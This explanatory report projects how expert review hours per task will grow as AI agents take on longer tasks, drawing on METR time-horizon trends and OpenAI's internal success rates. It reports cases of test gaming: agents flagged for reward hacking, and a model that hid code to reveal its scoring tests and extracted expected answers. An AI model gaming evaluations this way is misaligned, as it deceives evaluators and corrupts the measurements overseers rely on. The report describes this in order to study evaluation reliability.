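# Projecting expert review hours per task as AI agents take on longer tasks

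## What a projection of review hours contains

A projection of review hours estimates how the expert time needed to judge AI agents' work will grow as their tasks get longer. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, running commands and editing files over many steps until it finishes a piece of work. Researchers measure how demanding that work is by the hours a skilled human would need to do it, and by this measure the length of the tasks agents can complete has been doubling every few months. If an expert needs two hours to judge a day's worth of work, a month's worth might take a full working week.

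No one seems to have published a forecast of expert review hours per task, but there are published measurements and models of their components. The projections combine these arithmetically with a few assumptions, so they can be no more accurate than their inputs.

### Why agent work takes up expert time

The most familiar reason for review is acceptance, which means deciding whether the work is fit to use. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) analyse such a workflow in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. An expert reviews a sample from the model, asks for another if it falls short, and does the job by hand if no sample is good enough.

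Training also takes review time, because developers train models partly on human judgments of their output. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that complex behaviour is difficult to evaluate at all. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A grader sometimes only needs to rank two attempts, which may not take the same time as certifying that one of them is safe to use.

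Reviewers also look for failures that don't show up in the score. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has to do this before it can trust its own measurements. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring instead of doing the task (a "reward hack"), and several people then check those runs.

Longer tasks could increase review time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) note that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. They argue that human checking becomes the scarce resource as agents take on longer tasks, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing the work while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Their model is theoretical, and their argument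 does not establish how steeply checking time rises with task length.

Intuition is a poor guide to how steeply review hours rise with task length. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on automated verification, observes that a long piece of work contains many claims that can be right or wrong independently. If a reviewer checks them all, doubling the number of claims doubles the checking. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changes to the outside world mattered, a renamed account and a message sent to the wrong person. A reviewer who knew where to look could have judged that run from those two items, though knowing where to look is a good part of the job. Where the parts of a project depend on one another, a reviewer must also check the connections, so the hours could grow faster than the length.

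### The terms, with one example

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, lists a task that takes a human eight hours. The task is to write custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a Python tool that tests trading strategies on past data. The goal is to make the tool thirty times faster while keeping every function intact. Suppose an agent submits a solution and an engineer reviews it by reading the code, comparing its results with the old tool's and timing both. This example assumes the review takes two hours.

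| Term | Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | T | Hours a skilled human would need to do the task | 8 |
| Time horizon | | Task length at which evaluators predict that an agent succeeds at a stated rate, 50% by default | 16 hours in April 2026 |
| Doubling time | D | Months in which the time horizon doubles | 4 or 7 |
| Review hours | R | Expert hours spent judging one finished piece of work, without repairing it | 2 |
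| Review-to-task ratio | r | R divided by T, at a given task length | 0.25 |
| Scaling exponent | b | Power of task length with which review hours grow | 1 |
| Success rate | p | Probability that one attempt is good enough to accept | 0.5 |
| Review share | s | Fraction of finished tasks that an expert reviews | 1 |

Task length differs from the time an agent spends running. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The gap can be much wider. The benchmark *SWE-Marathon* (2026) sets 20 software tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and gives agents between 2 and 10 hours for each. Mistakes can also increase running time without making the task harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations.

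A task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Several reviewers could divide those problems among themselves and check each one separately, but reviewing a genuine thousand-hour project means judging parts that depend on each other. The "skilled human" METR has in mind is a capable newcomer to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. If the reviewer already knows the project well, review hours and task length come from two different kinds of worker, and the ratio of review hours to task length looks smaller than it would if task length were the time the reviewer would need to do the task.

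The time horizon comes from a curve. Kwa and colleagues record how often an agent succeeds on tasks of known length and fit

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the task length, h the agent's horizon, β the steepness with which success falls as tasks lengthen, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half. It follows that success rate and task length are not separate choices: anyone who assumes that agents work at their 50% horizon has already assumed that about half the attempts fail. Even that may flatter the agents. METR scores its tasks automatically, and it found in follow-up work that performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic, which is closer to what an expert reviewer does.

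Review hours do not include repair. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also separates the two in its cost formula for a delegated task, which adds the cost of the AI, the cost of verification, and the cost of redoing the work multiplied by the probability that an error occurs and the worker catches it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, also separates checking from repair and derives from this that the speedup from using AI cannot exceed the unaided working time divided by the time spent specifying the task, waiting and checking. In the example, even if specifying and waiting took no time, the engineer would be at most four times faster (8 ÷ 2), however good the agent is.

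### The two equations

Let m be the number of months since April 2026. Task length is then

**T = 16 × 2^(m/D)**

and review hours are

**R = 2 × (T/8)^b**

In the equation, T starts at 16 hours and doubles every D months. This extends the exponential trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted to past models. It also rests on the assumption that reviewers always check tasks at the agents' 50% horizon, though people may well give agents shorter tasks.

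The equation for R matches the running example at T = 8, where the bracket equals 1 and R is 2 hours whatever the exponent b. At other task lengths R depends on b, since each doubling of task length multiplies review hours by 2^b. This factor is 2 when b is 1, about 1.62 when b is 0.7, and about 2.30 when b is 1.2.

Putting T into the equation for R gives

R = 2 × (2 × 2^(m/D))^b = 2^(1+b) × 2^(bm/D)

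The factor 2^(1+b) does not change with time. The other factor doubles whenever bm/D goes up by 1, which happens each time m goes up by D/b. **Review hours therefore double every D/b months.**

With D = 4 and b = 0.7, the task length in April 2026 is 16 hours and the review takes 2 × 2^0.7 = 3.25 hours. Four months later the task length has doubled to 32 hours, but review time has risen only 62%, to 2 × 4^0.7 = 5.28 hours. Review time doubles from its April level to 6.50 hours after 4 ÷ 0.7 = 5.7 months, when the task is about 43 hours long.

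A good estimate of D is of limited use without an estimate of b. Review hours double about every seven months whether D is four months and b is 0.57, or D is seven months and b is 1. The exponent b also affects the ratio r, which equals 0.25 × (T/8)^(b−1) and so stays at 0.25 only if b is 1. If b is 0.7, r falls to about 0.16 for a 32-hour task, so a quoted ratio is incomplete without the task length it applies to.

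The form of the equation for R is also an assumption. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker who checks optimally spends κ × ln(q/q†) minutes on it, where q is the chance that the draft is defective, q† is the error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile, and κ is the average time needed to find an existing defect. Task length is not in the formula, so it can affect checking time only by changing one of these quantities, most obviously by making defects slower to find. Reliability has a direct but weak effect, since a tenfold fall in the error rate reduces checking time by about 2.3κ minutes. The equation for R has no term for reliability, which would be a serious gap if agents were becoming more reliable on the tasks under review. At the 50% horizon they are not, because tasks there, by definition, lengthen just fast enough to keep the success rate at one half. The gap is more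 serious for work well inside the horizon.

### Per task, per accepted result, per hour of work replaced

People who talk about the cost of review can mean quite different numbers.

Review hours *per task* are R, which is 2 hours in the example. Review hours *per accepted result* also include time spent reviewing rejected attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and gets a full review, an expert reviews 1/p attempts on average to find an acceptable one, which takes R/p hours. With a success rate of one half, that is 4 hours.

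Review hours *per hour of human work replaced* are review hours divided by the length of the work. If every finished task counts as work replaced, the figure is R/T, the review-to-task ratio, which is fifteen minutes of review per hour replaced. If only accepted work counts, it is R/(pT), which is thirty minutes at a success rate of one half. For a given success rate, both versions follow the same trend as tasks get longer.

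With b = 1, review hours per task grow in proportion to task length, so review hours per hour of work replaced stay constant. For example, if an organisation gives agents 320 hours of human-equivalent work a month in increasingly long tasks, and an expert reviews each task once, the total review hours per month stay the same.

| Task length (hours) | Tasks per month | Review per task, b = 1 | Total review, b = 1 | Total review, b = 0.7 | Total review, b = 1.2 |
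|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 32 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 53 | 106 |
| 160 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 33 | 146 |

At b = 1, the review time for a single task goes from two hours to a full working week, but the organisation's total stays at 80 hours a month and rises only if agents do more work overall. If b is below 1, the same amount of work takes fewer hours to review as tasks get longer, and if b is above 1, it takes more.

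Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar argument about computing bills. It argues that the cost of running a model on one task has risen sharply because the tasks are longer, while the cost of a task at the 50% horizon has stayed at roughly 3% of what a human would charge. This is no evidence about b, because it concerns computing power. But it is just as easy with review to mistake a rise per task for a rise per unit of work.

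Long reviews still cause problems. A 40-hour review occupies an expert for a week before there is a verdict, and a rejection then discards 160 hours' worth of work at once. The workload is also unlikely to stay constant when agents are cheap to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more patches. The equations for T and R do not include the total amount of work agents will do, which has to be forecast separately.

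If experts review only a share s of finished tasks, the mean review time per finished task is s × R, where R is the mean time per reviewed task. For example, if they review a quarter of finished tasks and each review takes two hours, the mean is half an hour per finished task.

### The base case

The projections all start from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026, a doubling time of 4 or 7 months, 2 hours of review for an 8-hour task, b = 1, and one review of every task. With these values, a review takes 4 hours in April 2026. A year later it takes 32 hours if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and about 13 hours if it doubles every 7 months.

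Each of these values is an assumption to be tested. Sixteen hours is the point above which METR calls its measurements unreliable, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. The seven-month doubling time matches the trend that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, but METR (2026) has since measured a doubling time of 89 days for the period from 2024, which is shorter than either value in the base case. The two hours of review are a round number. An exponent of 1 is the simplest choice, but that isn't evidence that it is correct. The base case also assumes a single review of every task, which sets the review share at 1 and leaves out repeat attempts. It therefore gives hours per task, and the hours per accepted result will be higher wherever agents fail.

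## How fast measured task horizons are growing

The base case takes its 16-hour starting horizon and its doubling time of four or seven months from METR's benchmark. The doubling time is better supported, because METR's data give a fairly narrow range of growth rates for any given period but leave the horizons of the best recent models uncertain by a factor of several. This difference comes from how METR derives a trend from timed tasks.

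### From timed tasks to a trend

METR measures tasks by how long they take humans because that time predicts whether a model succeeds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR post that announced the measure, suggests this is because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. If two people finish in four and nine hours, the length is √(4 × 9), or six hours. Where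 METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed during quality checks.

Then each agent makes six independent attempts at every task, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. METR fits the logistic curve to the results and reads both the 50% and the 80% horizon off it. Setting p to 0.8 in the curve's formula, with natural logarithms, gives

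80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

The 80% figure is therefore fragile. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought" and warns that it is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because a single steepness parameter shapes both ends of the curve. A model that improves on very hard tasks can even have a *lower* 80% horizon, because its extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only on shorter tasks.

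The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR looked at how GPT-5, then credited with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a failed task again may therefore not help.

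METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of models' horizons against release date, using models that were the best available when they were released. If the logarithm is base 2 and the line rises by c per month, horizons double every 1/c months.

### The doubling time depends on where the data begin

In January 2026, METR replaced the first version of its benchmark suite, from March 2025, with the current one. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times under both suites, with METR's intervals where it reports them. The last column gives the yearly growth calculated from the newer figures.

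| Models from | Doubling time, old suite (days) | Doubling time, new suite (days) | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

The new figures are about 6.5, 4.3 and 2.9 months (METR rounds the first to seven). METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the 2019 row combines old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new scores for later models.

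The start date affects the estimated doubling time more than any other factor here. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. When METR changed the task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of early models and raised those of later ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so track a slightly different trend.

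The 89-day figure deserves the least weight of the three because it is based on the shortest stretch of data and METR gives no uncertainty interval for it. Across all years, the new suite includes only 11 models that led the field at release, and fewer than 11 of those were released in 2024 or later.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs roughly as METR assumes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

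GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Almost all the growth between them fell in the easy stretch, so a doubling time measured from 2023 could overstate the models' progress. But growth has been at least as fast beyond that stretch. In the January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a fifth. Even if the whole correction applied to Opus 4.5, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. Two models are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that the speed-up was an artefact of easy tasks.

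On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Second-hand reports give a new doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. This figure should be treated as provisional.

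A doubling time of four months is thus a fair estimate of the recent trend, though growth may be slightly faster. The seven-month estimate covers the whole period since GPT-2, and using it as a forecast now assumes that growth will slow down.

### Why the horizons themselves are less certain

The next table shows how quickly the uncertainty has grown. All the figures are METR's. Those up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from January, before the correction, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 are as reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

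| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more | Beyond the reliable range |

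The top of the interval is about four times the bottom for Opus 4.5 and thirteen times the bottom for Opus 4.6. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to bracket its ability, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. He quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Far fewer 80% horizons are available. Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that implies a steepness of 1, at which the same agent would succeed on two thirds of 8-hour tasks and one third of 32-hour tasks. A longer 50% horizon with the same 80% horizon would mean a flatter curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off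 by an order of magnitude.

The figures for how long tasks take people are least reliable at the task lengths the best models now reach. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Few long tasks are timed because paying several specialists to spend days on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail. A 12-hour horizon therefore depends largely on estimates of how long tasks would take people.

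Cheating also makes measured horizons uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same agent set-up. The model hid code in some intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on which cheating runs METR caught and how it counted them. No way of counting them is obviously correct, because a run scored as a failure might have been an honest success if the model had not found a shortcut.

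Horizon estimates have also become more sensitive to analysis choices. In March, METR (2026) found a mistake in how it had applied regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR links this sensitivity to the task suite's saturation, because with few failures left to fit, the estimates depend more on the curve's shape.

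*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post of 29 November, tests how errors in the human task times affect METR's results. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, while the reanalysis allows for small samples, failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. Including this uncertainty widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The author says that AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public.

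If every human time is too long by the same factor k, every horizon is also too long by k, and every point on the logarithmic chart shifts up by log k. This leaves the slope, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler notes that METR's stronger contractors may have worked on the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short by an average professional's standard, and recent models' horizons are understated. The effect on the slope would probably be modest. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were twice as long, the doubling time would be 4.3 months.

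If the measured task horizon is too high or too low, a projection will reach each later value too early or too late. An error by a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts each date by about five months if the doubling time is four months, and by a little over eight months if it is seven.

### Which way the 16-hour start errs

METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it added Mythos Preview to its chart. The base case's starting value of 16 hours is therefore the upper limit of METR's reliable range, and for the best model of that spring it is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate. It is consistent with the trend, since horizons would have reached 15 to 17 hours by April if they had kept doubling every four to seven months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February.

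The November update suggests that a 16-hour horizon is more likely too low than too high for this kind of task, since METR needed much longer tasks to keep measuring. Correcting for failed human attempts would also raise it, to between 20 and 24 hours.

An estimate that Naam reproduces gives less support for starting the projection higher. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used an internal capability index from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to estimate that the best available models could now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He probably means at 50% success, because Naam's own 80% conversions come out at under nine hours. By November, the base case reaches 32 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 54 hours with a four-month one. Todd's range fits the seven-month path better, and a higher start would push the four-month path further above it. But his figure is converted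 from an index, and METR's warning about its measurements applies to the data behind that conversion.

For self-contained software tasks that a program can score, 16 hours is more likely too low than too high. It is probably too high for work that calls for judgment, and the November update is more informative about that work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful, though its account is third-hand and METR's own wording may be milder. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tasks, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. These results don't translate into hours, so they can't provide an alternative starting value. But they show that no single horizon covers both kinds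 of work, and an expert reviewer is likely to see plenty of work that calls for judgment.

### Continued, faster or slower doubling

METR bases its case for continued exponential growth on the data so far. In its 2025 paper, it compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which accelerates without limit, and found that the exponential fitted much better. It also sees no sign of growth levelling off. It chose not to fit an S-shaped curve because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

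That comparison used models up to March 2025, before most of the recent speed-up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trend shapes to the newer data. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that the exponential will last. The better reason to expect it to last is that it has held for about six years, through several changes in how developers train models.

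People who expect faster growth think AI is already speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that the company's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop the trend. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

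The public can check little of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but this is their own estimate, and the models are not improving at anywhere near 12 times the old rate.

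Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI compiles, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the rule also held for Anthropic's version of the index, growth at 1.9 times the old rate would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months. Applying the same factor to the four-month figure, to get about two months, would count part of the speed-up twice, because METR's recent doubling times already include some models from after October 2025, when the speed-up began.

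Some forecasters expect much faster growth. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as saying that an "intelligence explosion" now seems to be coming in 2027. On that view, the doubling time would not stay constant, because each generation of models shortens the next one's development. The same article says many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested.

The argument for slower growth concerns reinforcement learning, in which a developer lets a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to success. Developers could expand it quickly while it used only a small part of their computing budget, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Some forecasters who follow METR's data expected this to slow the trend in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported for November is slightly longer than the 89-day figure, but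 a change of task suite could explain the difference equally well.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have focused their reinforcement learning. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth benchmark, but it had too little early data to be sure. Task horizons could therefore keep growing at the present rate on METR's software tasks while still growing more slowly on tasks that a program can't score.

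Developers might also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi expects pacing or a pause to lengthen timelines and warns that small differences in acceleration lead to dramatic differences later. In the equation for T, a one-off pause of three months delays every later horizon by three months. A lasting slowdown raises D and has a much larger effect. Over two years, horizons grow 64-fold if they double every four months, but only about 11-fold if they double every seven.

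### Objections to the benchmark

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and its human completion times come from a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers. METR's own paper supports the first criticism. It says the tasks don't involve other agents, rarely require economising on a scarce resource, and seldom punish a mistake. Because a program has to score them, they also leave little room for open-ended choices or value judgments.

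METR concedes most of this. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than real economic work, and its 2025 paper found that agents do worse as tasks get messier. Its answer on the sample is less satisfying. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but that is evidence of their competence, not of how many there were or how typical they are. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is more useful here. It suggests that a small or skewed sample would distort the horizons considerably but the growth rate very little, as long as the skew is similar for short and long tasks.

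In defence of the trend, METR cites follow-up work that found similar exponential growth in other domains, though at very different levels. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that those benchmarks share the same faults. Many of their human completion times are annotators' guesses, the tasks are no more realistic, and developers tune their models for all of them. He is right that this makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks, because benchmarks that developers are all trying to beat tend to rise together.

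Psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accepts that models have become much better at coding but thinks people read too much into the chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responds to the Mythos Preview result by arguing that 50% is a low bar for a technology whose main weakness is unreliability. He also points out that a task suite that looks too easy at 50% success still leaves plenty of room for improvement at 80 or 95%. He notes that the chart covers only software, and that an engineer's real job may include projects lasting months or years.

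METR agrees about the scope in its list of common misreadings. On reliability, it replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that the result would be far more sensitive to a few broken ones. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This argument is weaker than it sounds because both horizons come from one two-parameter curve, so they move in parallel whenever the fitted steepness stays about the same. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that they are not fully independent.

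Neither critic shows that the doubling time is wrong for the tasks METR measures. They question whether those tasks resemble the work that experts will have to review, and figures from inside the companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

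## How long the tasks are that agents complete in real work

The base case sets task length equal to METR's benchmark horizon, but experts review the tasks people actually give agents. The base case puts task length at 29 to 45 hours by October 2026, while OpenAI's figures for its own research staff suggest a 50% horizon of about two hours in the same month. A difference that large would change any projection of review hours, and how to handle it depends on its cause.

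### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI first published such figures in September 2026. An AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated to agents, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and its chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

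In November OpenAI published an update with a longer series. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, points out that the method had changed too, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. The update gives these rates of success without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In March, researchers were already delegating tasks of four to eight hours, even though agents finished only about one in eight of them alone. Contrary to the base case's assumption, people evidently don't limit themselves to tasks at the 50% horizon.

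People also intervene while agents work. In September OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of these tasks that agents finished alone were less than half of the successes, so more than 70% succeeded overall. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two methods, but it suggests that reviewers receive finished work on longer tasks than agents can manage alone. The time people spend steering agents is in addition to review hours.

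TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. An expert might therefore accept less of the agents' work than the success rates imply.

### A rough horizon from two groups of tasks

The table allows a rough estimate of the 50% horizon. We use the geometric midpoint of each group as its typical task length, which gives √(2 × 4) = 2.83 hours and √(4 × 8) = 5.66 hours, one doubling apart. We then convert each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On METR's logistic curve, log-odds fall linearly with the logarithm of task length and equal zero at 50% success.

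In October the log-odds were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a fall of 0.46 per doubling of task length. The log-odds would therefore be zero for tasks 0.16 ÷ 0.46 = 0.35 doublings shorter than 2.83 hours, which puts the horizon at 2.83 ÷ 2^0.35 = 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March, with log-odds of −1.21 and −1.90, gives about 0.85 hours. The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or 1.4 doublings, a rate of **one doubling about every five months**.

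That lies between the base case's four and seven months, but the estimate is fragile. Any two points fit a straight line, so they can't show whether a straight line is the right shape. The March horizon is also well below the shortest tasks in the table, and extending the line that far magnifies small errors. The doubling time would be three months if the 13% for March had been 16%, and eight months if it had been 10%.

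Another way to estimate the horizon is to fix the steepness in advance. METR's July 2025 post *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that the log-odds of success fall by an average of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on METR's own benchmark. With that steepness in both months, the horizon rises from about 0.7 hours to 2.5, doubling every 3.6 months. The October estimate is therefore fairly stable across methods, at two to two and a half hours, but the growth rate could be anything from moderate to very fast.

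The mix of tasks adds further uncertainty, because success varies widely with the kind of work. Agents working alone succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of assignments to launch them, and 25% of assignments to write code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian press, adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and evaluating models.

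Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. If a quarter of researchers' tasks switched from serving code to run monitoring, overall success would rise by 13.5 percentage points without any better model, which is more than half the rise in the two-to-four-hour group.

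Data from OpenAI's September post give some reason to suspect this. Measured by the text agents produced, technical help and run monitoring had grown notably since January, and agents do best at these kinds of work. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more higher-level work, which would hold down the success rate. Without success rates for a fixed set of tasks, no one outside the company can tell which effect was stronger.

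OpenAI claimed in September to have an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim and a two-hour horizon can both be true, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. On the October line, an agent would finish a 24-hour task alone about one time in six.

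### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

Naam uses an 80% success rate and gets much shorter task lengths, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the tools that agents use. He says uncertainty about these adjustments does not change his overall conclusions much.

Some adjustment is reasonable, because impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, and one task in ten is impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on eight in nine of the possible ones. On METR's curve, it reaches that rate only on tasks up to an eighth as long as its original 50% horizon. Its apparent 80% horizon is therefore halved, while its apparent 50% horizon falls by only a fifth.

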